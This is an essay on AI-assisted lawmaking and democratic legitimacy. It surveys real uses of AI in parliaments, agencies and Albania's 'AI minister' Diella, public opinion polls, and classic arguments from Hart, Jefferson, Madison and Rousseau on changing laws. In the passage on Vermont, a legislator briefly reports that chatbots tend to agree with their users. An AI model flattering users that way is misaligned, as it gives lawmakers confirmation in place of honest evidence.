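# AI-Assisted Lawmaking and Democratic Legitimacy

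## What does it mean for an AI-made rule to be legitimate?

AI-assisted lawmaking is the use of artificial intelligence to research, write, choose or revise legal rules, including statutes, agency regulations and town by-laws. In *Risks Without Rights?*, Rangone and Megale (2025) list parliaments and agencies that already use AI to draft amendments, look for contradictions in existing law and sort public comments. Democratic legitimacy concerns what gives a government, or a single rule, the moral standing to direct people who may disagree with it.

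Suppose the elected council of a city of half a million people wants to charge drivers to enter the centre on weekdays, and has bought an AI system to help set the price. The system uses data from traffic counts, air-quality sensors, bus loads and shop takings. It forecasts that a charge of €6 a day would cut traffic by 15 per cent and a charge of €9 by 22 per cent. The higher charge would cost a low-paid worker who has to drive about €60 a month more than the lower one. Exempting night-shift hospital staff would shrink the traffic reduction by two percentage points. Someone then has to decide the price and the exemptions, and drivers who aren't exempt have to pay.

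The part of the system that handles text would be a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. This is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it composes an answer by predicting repeatedly. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that developers then train the model further, partly on human feedback, and add restrictions they choose. The model can summarise residents' letters or draft a by-law.

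### Legitimacy and authority

The word "legitimacy" has a normative sense and a descriptive one. In the normative sense, the charge is legitimate if the city has the moral standing to impose it. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if residents believe the city has that standing, rightly or wrongly. The descriptive sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he explained the stability of regimes by people's faith in tradition, in a leader or in legality. Opinion polls can measure legitimacy in this sense, but they cannot settle the normative question, because residents might welcome a charge that nobody had the right to impose or resent one that was properly enacted. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word in the descriptive sense and warns that even a perfectly benevolent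 AI system could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because good performance does not guarantee public recognition. Philosophers who write "legitimacy" without an adjective usually mean the normative kind.

John Rawls thought that legitimacy demands less than justice, so a charge that the council adopts properly could fall too hard on the low-paid and still be legitimate. Philosophers disagree about whether a just charge can be illegitimate, which is the more interesting question for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Rawls, who held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate, with Philip Pettit, who holds that a state that imposes its order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate however just the order is. Suppose the software finds an ideally fair price and imposes it without anyone's vote. A follower of Pettit can object while admitting that no council would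 have found a better price, whereas a follower of Rawls would first have to ask whether institutions that skip the vote can be just at all.

Authority is the right to issue directives that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes the theoretical authority of an expert, whose advice a layperson may take or leave, from practical authority, which gives people reasons to act and normally imposes duties on them. A traffic model can be an excellent source of advice without drivers having a duty to pay the €9 it recommends. Most theorists also hold that the duty is content-independent, so a driver who is sure that €5 would be the right price still owes €6 because the proper body has set it. Not everyone thinks practical authority depends on democracy. On Joseph Raz's account, someone has authority over you if following their directives would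 help you comply with the reasons that already apply to you better than acting on your own judgement would. That test does not by itself exclude a sufficiently good machine.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, instead separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are entitled to use it. He uses "legitimacy" only for the second question and "authority" only for the third. An elected council that sets the charge by a secret formula falls short on legitimacy, while a software contractor that adjusts the price scrupulously, by published rules, but without a mandate lacks authority. Lazar adds a publicity requirement to both standards, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power meet them. He imagines a town that decides to deputise 100 litter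 constables, lets a computer pick them at random and in secret, and keeps no record. The next day no constable can prove a right to fine anyone, and in his view the residents have failed to confer the authority they meant to.

### Input and output legitimacy

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) draws two sources of democratic legitimacy from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people," means that binding decisions should originate in the citizens' authentic preferences. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people," means that decisions should serve the citizens' common interest. Scharpf's account of output legitimacy includes not only efficiency but also the protection of individuals and minorities against abuse by the majority, so a charge that empties the streets and strands disabled drivers does badly on output as well.

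Much of the appeal of the city's software lies on the output side. If it finds a price that clears the air at lower cost, the results improve, while citizens' part in the decision stays the same or shrinks. Scharpf (2003) argued in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that, at the national level, performance in one dimension of legitimacy does not fully make up for a deficit in the other. He also argued that the need for legitimation rises with the interests at stake, which would explain why hardly anyone wants a vote on the timing of traffic lights but more people want one on a daily charge.

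Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed a 30 per cent tax, which went as a donation to organisations from a list of ten. For a small fee, they could replace a random choice of recipient with a vote under one of three voting rules. The more personal influence a rule gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more reliably they paid the tax. Most participants also believed, correctly, that others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable, and Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly as a way to get a good result, rather than for its own sake. The participants were mostly students giving away small sums, and the finding concerns descriptive legitimacy, so it does not settle whether a good result would justify taking their say away.

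### What it takes to change a rule

The council's first price will be wrong in some respect, or will become wrong when a bus route closes or a new majority takes office. A democratic update mechanism is any procedure by which citizens, or people answerable to them, can amend, repeal or replace a rule. Examples include elections, amendments, referendums and sunset clauses, which make a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Philosophers disagree about why changeability matters to legitimacy, but the parts of such a mechanism are easier to state. The five questions below identify those parts, with answers for a charge that the council sets by ordinary vote.

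- Who may propose a change? Any councillor, and residents by petition.
- Who decides? The full council, by majority, in open session.
- What reasons must they give? A written statement of what the charge is for and what evidence supports the price.
- Who answers for the result? The councillors who voted for it. This is accountability: they must explain the decision to a forum, such as a court or the electorate, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.
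- How can the city undo the change? By another majority vote, with effect from the following month.

Software can change some of these answers without changing others. If the system reprices the charge every night, the charge becomes a self-revising rule, one whose content changes by formula or algorithm without a new vote. The council can still undo the rule by switching the system off. But no one has given a reason for Tuesday's €7.40, and it is unclear which councillor, if any, is accountable for it.

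### Five degrees of automation

Legislative judgement is the choice among competing values and interests that a law settles. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, distinguishes it from what he calls epistemic functions in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). Epistemic functions are the work of acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. In legislative judgement, democratically authorised institutions decide the law's future direction, balance competing public interests, justify their choices in public and take responsibility for them. Zamboni argues that AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic work but that the judgement should stay with the legislature. He adds that the knowledge an AI system can offer depends on the past, whereas legislation shapes a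 future.

In the city, it is a forecast that €9 takes seven more points off the traffic than €6. Whether seven points are worth €60 a month from low-paid drivers is a judgement. The council could try to hand over that question too, by telling the software to choose the price *p* that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$D(p) + a\,P(p) + b\,H(p)$$

*D* is delay, *P* is pollution and *H* is hardship to poorer drivers. The judgement now lies in choosing the weights *a* and *b*. A large *b* favours €6 and a small *b* favours €9, but traffic data cannot determine which *b* is right.

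An AI system's job determines how much of this judgement it takes over. In a standard model of automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For lawmaking, a finer division between analysis and decision is helpful. It gives five degrees of automation: research, drafting, recommendation, decision within legal limits, and decision without such limits.

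When the AI system only does research, it counts cars, forecasts effects and summarises residents' letters, which is epistemic work in Zamboni's sense. The council still makes the judgement, provided it can see what the summaries leave out.

When the system drafts, it turns the council's instructions into the text of a by-law. The council nominally keeps the judgement, but the text has to define "resident" and "commercial vehicle", and each definition determines who pays. Rangone and Megale class drafting as a "core" use of AI, part of the decision-making process itself, because it may limit the decision-maker's autonomy of judgement. An experiment gives this concern some support. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 sessions of simulated assemblies that drafted a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. They tested six families of language model, with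 one family playing all the delegates in each session. Of the 627 clauses produced, those on cognitive autonomy and expression made up half of one family's output and 12 per cent of another's. A constitution for machines is very different from a parking by-law, and Ricaud and Galushko see the method as an aid to human lawmakers. Still, the difference between families suggests that the choice of drafting tool can affect a text's content before anyone votes on it.

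Scholars disagree most about how much lawmakers hand over to AI when it recommends a rule. Here, the system proposes a €9 charge with no exemptions, and the council votes on it. Bresciani and Palmirani (2024), in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, use a formal test: AI makes decisions only if a legal norm authorises it to take binding ones without human intervention, and otherwise it assists. Some object that people tend to accept whatever a machine proposes. They reply that education can correct the habit, and that a politician who always follows the machine has made a political choice so long as the law leaves her free to do otherwise. By that test, a council that has approved fifty recommendations out of fifty still holds legislative judgement. But if holding that judgement means weighing drivers' interests against air quality, the council may have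 given it up. It has kept the responsibility on Zamboni's list, but it is doubtful whether it has done any of the balancing.

Language models don't balance competing values neutrally either. Engel and his colleagues gave four models three moral dilemmas, each about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the three, Claude was very hesitant to sacrifice the person, while the other models did so readily. If a council asks a model what the charge should be, the answer may well reflect a similar leaning.

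At the next degree, the council delegates to the system, giving it a power to decide within limits and subject to recall. The by-law might require it to cut traffic by at least 15 per cent with the least hardship, allow any price from €4 to €10, and let the council overrule it at any time. Some legislative judgement passes to the system, though less if the council sets tighter limits. Independent central banks and regulators already work this way. As Scharpf notes, legislation specifies their purposes and means, and ordinary legislation can reverse their choices or end their independence. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues for similar delegation to AI systems that help to govern AI. It would be for specific purposes under a guiding principle, with duties to give reasons and, in some cases, an accountable human who accepts or rejects the result.

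Without such limits, the system sets the aims as well as the price, no ordinary vote can recall it, and legislators no longer exercise any judgement. Some cases fall between this and bounded delegation, because limits exist but elected bodies can hardly change them. The European Central Bank's mandate to maintain price stability, for example, is set by a treaty that can be amended only if every member state ratifies the change. Scharpf judged the bank more insulated from elected governments than any national central bank. A city could put itself in a similar position by writing its pricing system into a thirty-year contract.

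### The central question

John Nay, who works on law and AI, has described democratic lawmaking as a process that keeps updating its results to "the evolving will of the people". The central question is whether this can stay true as AI systems take over more of the work, with citizens still able to get a rule changed by means they control and to find somebody who must answer for it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that law may lose legitimacy if its rules no longer come from human participation and decision, or if AI systems cannot meet the demands for transparency and public explanation on which accountability depends. Where the rules govern AI itself, AI systems would in effect be writing the law they are subject to, with no legitimate authority to do so. One response is to restrict the role of AI and keep consequential legal decisions in human hands, though the paper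 allows that the case for this could change as new views of AI's place in society emerge.

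## Where is AI used in lawmaking, and do citizens accept it?

Parliaments mostly use AI for research and drafting, the two lowest of the five degrees of automation. Elected members still cast the final vote, so they still hold the formal power to make law. How much they know about what they vote for is less certain and differs a good deal between cases.

### Research and checking

The Italian Senate uses AI to manage very large numbers of amendments. The software groups similar amendments, finds overlaps and flags possible filibustering, the tactic of delaying a vote with a flood of proposals (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Staff then compare the substance, and senators decide. The grouping can still affect the result. If the software puts an amendment among forty near-duplicates and misses the one clause that makes it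 different, a senator may never hear about that clause. The Chamber of Deputies, Italy's lower house, backs a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a programme, Ulysses, that analyses and classifies legislative material. The Chamber is adding an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. Deputies still vote on every bill. The British government uses a similar tool, Consult, one step earlier in the process to sort the public's replies to consultations.

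In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested an AI system that wrote first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause descriptions that accompany a bill. The office was concerned about over-reliance on AI and keeping control of its data. Explanatory notes are not law, and people still wrote the bills and voted on them. But a busy member of parliament may read the note instead of the clause, so an error in the note can affect her vote.

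In Estonia, an AI tool found a mistake that lawmakers had made in gambling-tax legislation. The mistake let online casinos avoid tax in 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public had built the tool by "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI. This is probably the strongest example in favour of using AI at the research stage, because the tool helped a citizen show lawmakers that a rule needed changing, while only parliament could amend the law. However, one success does not show how often such tools raise false alarms, which people also have to review.

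Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, uses language models in a similar supporting role. McQue describes one example in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Priestley was researching how other states protect the data they hold when a model pointed her to a law called the State Information Practices Act. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, about it and then introduced a bill based on California's version. Vermont legislators have no offices or paid staff, so a cheap research assistant helps them. Priestley also sees a danger, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and legislators often want evidence for bills they already support.

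The US Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses and bill summaries for Congress, got much worse results. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that under 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI*). Models have improved so much in two years that the figure is a poor guide to the newest ones. The service plans to test five AI products in the 2027 fiscal year. The result does show how demanding the standard is, since a summary that reads well can still mislead a member if it leaves out an exemption.

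### Drafting

The best-known early case of an AI-written law comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from. They passed it unanimously, it took effect in November 2023, and Rosário revealed its origin a few days later. The council made the final decision and could still repeal the ordinance, but its members might have read the text more carefully had they known that ChatGPT wrote it.

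AI drafting in the US Congress began as a demonstration in 2023, when California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution about AI whose text came from ChatGPT. Three years later, the practice is becoming routine in the House. Most of the strain falls on the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text.

That office was under pressure before chatbots existed. Burke (2025) reports in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that members introduced 6,536 bills, excluding resolutions, in the 114th Congress (2015–2016) and 9,709 in the 117th (2021–2022). ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, so AI cannot explain the increase. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), members introduced 10,564 bills, but the office prepared 30,494, because most drafts are never introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 per cent more than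 in the 114th. The office had 68 attorneys in the second year of the 118th Congress, so it prepared roughly 760 bills and amendments per attorney over the two years.

The office then received 5,623 requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, in early 2025, up 72 per cent from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Burke, who heads the office, did not attribute the increase to AI. His only comment to the committee about AI was that his office was working with others to understand its uses, benefits and risks.

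*AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises newer staffing figures that Burke gave in March 2026. The office had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff. The number of attorneys had grown by 59 per cent since the 116th Congress (2019–2020), but their average experience had fallen by 22 per cent, and 58 per cent of them had served for less than ten years. Hiring does not quickly solve this problem because, as Burke explained in 2025, the attorneys who know a field of law best also have to train newcomers in it, which takes them away from drafting.

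In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that AI had added to the office's workload. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, and four congressional staffers told him that using AI to draft was becoming routine. Stan quotes his article's most striking claim, that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to draft the bills from scratch. It comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office on the technology. Nobody has published timings to support it, and it may be truer of some kinds of bill than others. But the errors that Dahlkamp's sources describe are specific enough to take seriously.

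Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists several problems with these drafts. Some have cited earlier statutes wrongly. Others have defined "state" as the fifty states only, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who led the House Office of the Legislative Counsel until 2024, said that AI cannot determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

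The choice in Ballou's example takes more than legal skill, because it affects which families benefit. Suppose Congress wants to give families $1,000 towards childcare. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off the tax a family owes. A $1,000 deduction only lowers its taxable income, so a family that pays tax at 22 per cent saves $220. A family that owes no income tax gets nothing from the deduction, and nothing from the credit unless the law makes it refundable, but it can receive a grant in full. The strongest current models would surely explain these differences if a staffer asked, but even a better model could not determine which families the member of Congress meant to help. If the staffer asks only for "a bill to help with childcare costs", the model will probably pick one of the four options, and so make part of the legislative judgement itself.

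A lawyer in the office would normally notice the gap and ask about it. Burke says his office teaches staff to understand a bill and explain it to their member mainly through sessions in which attorneys and staffers draft together. Dahlkamp's sources said that staffers who use AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply. So even when the office fixes the text, the staffer who briefs the member may know less about it than she would have a few years ago.

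Some bills may not be repaired at all, because the office recently set up its first "formatting only" track to save time. Staff who bring their own text can have it laid out correctly without any legal review. Burke presented this as a way to concentrate legal expertise on clients who want it, and many proposals serve purposes for which perfect wording hardly matters. But the track also makes it easy for AI-written text to enter the House before any of its lawyers has read it for meaning. Priestley reports that policy staff in Vermont similarly worry that lobbyists could use AI to write amendments that reach a committee chair, and then become law, without a lawyer's review. She knew of no case where this had happened.

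AI looks somewhat better when compared with the old way of drafting laws. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that "20 year old interns" write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. The senior staff and members who check the interns' drafts can also check a model's. But Calo worries that because models learn from existing laws, they may pull new bills towards past practice when lawmakers want to depart from it.

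A large enough sample of bills might show whether AI models pull legislation in a political direction. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the blogger Nicholas Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classed 25 per cent of the documents in the latest three months of the Record as AI-generated. Most of these were tributes and other written remarks, and only about 3 per cent of floor speeches were largely AI-written. Decker then had Claude score the ideology of the texts. AI-written remarks were more socially progressive than the others in both parties, but he found no such change in substantive bills and no increase in the number of bills per member. The analysis is preliminary, and Decker has withdrawn one result after finding an error. Ideology scores would also miss the problem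 that worried Ballou, because a childcare credit and a childcare grant can look equally liberal while helping different families.

Some lawmakers use purpose-built tools instead of general chatbots. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, used a "Byrd Bot" to help prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule lets senators object to provisions that are not really about the budget. The tool searches documents and generates text designed to survive such objections. The group's members had already chosen the plan's aim, and Congress would still have to pass the bill.

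### Recommendation

Virginia uses software to suggest changes to existing rules. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then the governor, ordered every state agency to use a platform from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year, in an effort to cut regulation by a third. According to McQue, the platform combines laws, regulations and court decisions, searches regulations and guidance documents for text the state could streamline, and can propose new wording with citations. The responsible agency decides whether to adopt each proposal.

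Virginia's elected governor chose the target, and the software helps choose which requirements to cut. It takes legislative judgement to decide whether a reporting duty is red tape or the only way a regulator learns of a danger. An official who rejects the software's suggestion has to find the cuts elsewhere, so agreeing is probably easier. Bresciani and Palmirani's formal test would class this as assistance, because the officials are free to refuse. We would need to know how often they refuse, and why, to tell whether they use that freedom.

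Other governments also plan to use AI in lawmaking. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini in drafting rules, and the United Arab Emirates has announced a system that would suggest amendments to its laws.

### Albania's "AI minister"

Albania appears to be the only country to have put an AI system in its cabinet, judging by its government's announcements. The system, Diella, began as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and a role in public procurement, the process by which the state awards contracts. A speech to parliament in the voice of Diella's avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. Awarding contracts is not lawmaking, but a system that chose the winners by itself, within procurement law, would have reached the fourth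 degree of automation, a delegated power to decide.

Diella is not legally a minister. The decrees of September 2025 that appointed Rama and his cabinet gave the prime minister responsibility for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those passages, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure that the constitution does not provide for. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

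Much of the ruling is procedural. The court found that the passages concern one person, the prime minister, and lay down no general rule, so it could not review them in the abstract. It also held that these members lacked standing to bring a dispute over who holds which powers, because they had not lost any power of their own. The court described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and serves as an instrument for processing procurement data, so the constitution's rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

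The majority added principles that apply well beyond Diella. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. According to the Albanian news report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the body or official that holds the legal power remains responsible for anything an institution does through AI. The use of AI in public power needs a clear legal basis and human oversight, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

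Diella has apparently decided nothing so far. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) relays both findings and reports that anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating officials at the agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders for a criminal group. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do it. The case still casts doubt on the idea that a machine takes corruption out of procurement, because people decide what data it receives and how it ranks the bids.

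Diella's appointment and operation remain in force after the ruling, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026). If Diella starts to score bids, the court's principle will make the official who signs the contract answerable for the choice. That rule is sound, but it will be hard on an official who cannot tell why one bid scored higher than another. The Albanian digital expert Ilir Kristaqi demanded in ABC Color that a named person be legally answerable for whatever Diella decides. ABC Color reports that the government has never designated one.

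### What citizens say

One of the most quoted figures on public acceptance dates from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. For its *European Tech Insights* survey, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI with access to respondents' data. Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Within Europe, support was highest in Spain (66 per cent), followed by Italy (59) and Estonia (56), while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it.

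There are two reasons to be careful with the 51 per cent. If the sample was spread evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so even Estonia's majority is uncertain. The bigger problem is that the question combined two proposals, to have fewer politicians and to fill their seats with an AI. Someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could say yes without having thought much about the AI.

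An experiment can separate such motives better. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) randomly assigned 572 people in Germany to one of three descriptions of EU decision-making, in which politicians decided, an AI system decided alone, or the two decided together. Participants then rated input legitimacy, output legitimacy and "throughput" legitimacy, meaning the quality of the process in between.

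Respondents tended to see decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated the shared arrangement as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but considered it less open to citizens' participation. That last finding is the most interesting for lawmaking because most real uses of AI are shared arrangements. It suggests that people notice some loss of input even when humans stay involved and the results look just as good. However, the respondents were judging a short description, and in 2020 few of them could have used a language model.

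More recent polling shows little trust in governments' use of AI. Stokel-Walker cites an August 2025 survey in which 29 per cent of Britons trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. He also cites Edelman's annual trust barometer, in which more people distrusted than trusted the government in 11 of 28 countries. The British question covers all government uses of AI, from tax checks to policing, so it does not measure trust in AI for lawmaking specifically.

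Half of the Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an AI, while under a third of Britons trust their government to use one. National differences account for part of this gap, as the British were already sceptical in 2021. But distrust of politicians could also explain both results, because it gives people a reason to prefer an algorithm to a member of parliament and an equally good reason to distrust an algorithm that politicians control. If so, the 2021 survey partly measured how people felt about their representatives. Engel's tax experiment is compatible with this explanation, since people who want a say mainly to get good results might give it up if they thought a machine would do better.

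### Why acceptance is not enough

These findings all concern descriptive legitimacy, and approval is weak evidence of a right to rule, partly because people can accept only what they know about. The Porto Alegre council voted unanimously for an ordinance without knowing its origin, and most Americans have no way to tell which bills began in a chatbot. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who advises on AI, told McQue that the public cannot question how and why lawmakers used these tools. Lazar's publicity requirement is not met in such cases, even if people are content with the law.

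Presentation can also win approval without giving anyone a better claim to power. A warmer voice might raise Diella's ratings, for example, but it would not give the system any more right to award contracts. Diella appeared before parliament as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over what she says is the unlawful use of her image and voice.

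The most basic difficulty is that approving of an arrangement in a survey does not authorise it. Suppose a pollster asked every voter in a country, and 51 per cent said they would hand seats to an AI. The other 49 per cent would not have agreed to anything, and would have had no chance to argue or vote against it. A referendum would be different, because it gives everyone a vote under known rules after a public campaign. Even then, it would matter whether a later majority could take the seats back.

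Acceptance still matters in practice because a government whose citizens reject its methods will find its laws harder to enforce. Starke and Lünich's results suggest where people expect a loss. But opinions about AI change quickly. Someone who said yes in 2021 and has since changed her mind needs a way to act on that, which a survey does not provide.

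## Why does legitimacy depend on being able to change the rules?

A citizen who has changed her mind about a rule can act on her new view only if the law has a procedure for changing rules. Most countries have so many such procedures that it is hard to imagine doing without them, but the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to.

### Rules of change

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart describes a small community that lives only by primary rules, which require or forbid actions. Nobody can enact or repeal these rules. Habits slowly become duties, and old duties fade when people stop punishing those who ignore them. Hart's remedy is a "rule of change", a secondary rule (a rule about rules) that gives some person or body the power to introduce new primary rules and eliminate old ones. One example is a rule that lets a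 council adopt a congestion charge by majority vote. A "rule of recognition" sets the test officials use to identify which rules count as law, and any rule that passes is legally valid.

A valid rule can still lack legitimacy, as Hart's own theory shows. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he sets two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Ordinary people must generally obey the valid rules, even if only out of fear or inertia, and officials must accept the rules of recognition, change and adjudication as common standards. Citizens need not accept, or even understand, the way their law changes. Hart admits that a society in which only officials did so might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end up slaughtered, but he sees little reason to deny that it has a legal system.

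Hart imagines a kingdom where whatever King Rex enacts is law. This kingdom has a working rule of change. If officials accepted a statute that gave Rex's power to a computer program, the program's output would presumably be law on the same terms. So a rule of change is not enough to make law legitimate. Legitimacy also depends on who holds the power to change the rules and whether the people who live under them can get that power used.

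### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that laws should not outlive the people who made them. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, he started from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something, as a tenant uses a farm, without using it up or burdening whoever comes next. Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so their wishes cannot bind anyone. Because he also assumed that a society acts through its majority, he concluded that a law keeps its force only while most of the adults alive when it passed are still living.

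To turn this into a number of years, he used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that a government that keeps enforcing one after that acts by force and not by right. He applied the same limit to public debt.

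Jefferson anticipated the objection that people can repeal old laws they dislike, and answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to an expiry date. It might be if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but no government works like that. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions and bribery corrupt the legislature, and every proposal has to get past checks. An expiry date shifts the work from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who have to renew it. Jefferson is distinguishing people's formal power to change a law from their practical ability to get it changed.

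That distinction remains more convincing than the arithmetic. On his own figures, about 3 per cent of adults in any year came of age in the previous twelve months. A woman who turns 21 the day after a vote has to live for almost nineteen years under a law she had no part in making. That is far too long if her consent matters, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why the deaths of a majority of other people should release her from the law.

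### Madison on stability and silence

In his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison called the idea a great one and hoped it might restrain the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors, but he doubted that it could work. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would create factions, and if they failed to agree in time, the country would have no government.

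He thought the theory itself was mistaken about debts. People inherit improvements as well as debts, and a war to repel an invader benefits later generations. He believed the living may pass on a debt as long as it doesn't exceed the value of the benefits they pass on with it.

Ordinary laws would cause the most trouble, because most property rights depend on them. As the expiry date approached, property would lose value, and those who wanted to keep the old distribution would fight those who wanted a new one. Here Madison turned Jefferson's best point around. The obstacles that make repeal difficult would make renewal difficult too, and a failed renewal leaves people with no law at all. (AI drafting might make renewal cheaper today. But a legislature that renewed thousands of machine-prepared laws in one vote would hardly be reconsidering them.)

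Madison proposed tacit consent instead. If people do not object to an established law, we may infer that they assent to it. He suspected that no theory could do without tacit consent. He argued that majority rule is not a law of nature, so it must rest on an earlier agreement that everyone accepted. People born later never expressly accepted that agreement. Unless their silence counts as consent, they would have to approve either every law or majority rule itself when they came of age.

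Silence shows consent only if objecting could achieve something, and this is the weak point in Madison's answer. A driver who pays the congestion charge without complaint may agree with it, or she may know that nobody at the town hall can change what the software does. Madison's answer therefore depends on a practical way to repeal laws, which Jefferson said was missing. Where one exists, it is reasonable to expect people to obey an old law they never voted for. This position is more defensible than giving every law a fixed lifespan.

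### Can a people bind itself?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a sovereign people cannot close that route, even if a majority wants to for good reasons. His reason was that an obligation needs two parties. The people as a body can bind each citizen, because the citizen who obeys has a different role from the body that commands. But a people trying to bind itself as a body is like a man signing a contract with himself. No fundamental law can therefore bind the people as a body, "not even the social contract itself".

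Rousseau applied similar reasoning to handing over future decisions. He argued that the sovereign can say it now wills what a certain man wills, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is "absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". By this reasoning, a council may adopt the price its software recommends today, but cannot commit itself to wanting whatever price the software recommends next year. Like Madison, Rousseau lets silence count as consent, but only while the sovereign is free to object.

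The argument so far treats the people as a single party. Rousseau can do this because he assumes a general will directed at the common good, but real electorates divide into majorities and minorities. A constitutional limit can then work as a promise from whoever holds the majority to whoever does not, which supplies the two parties Rousseau thought a binding promise needs. He also thought the sovereign owed its subjects no guarantee because it could not wish to harm them, but a religious minority could not safely assume this of a majority.

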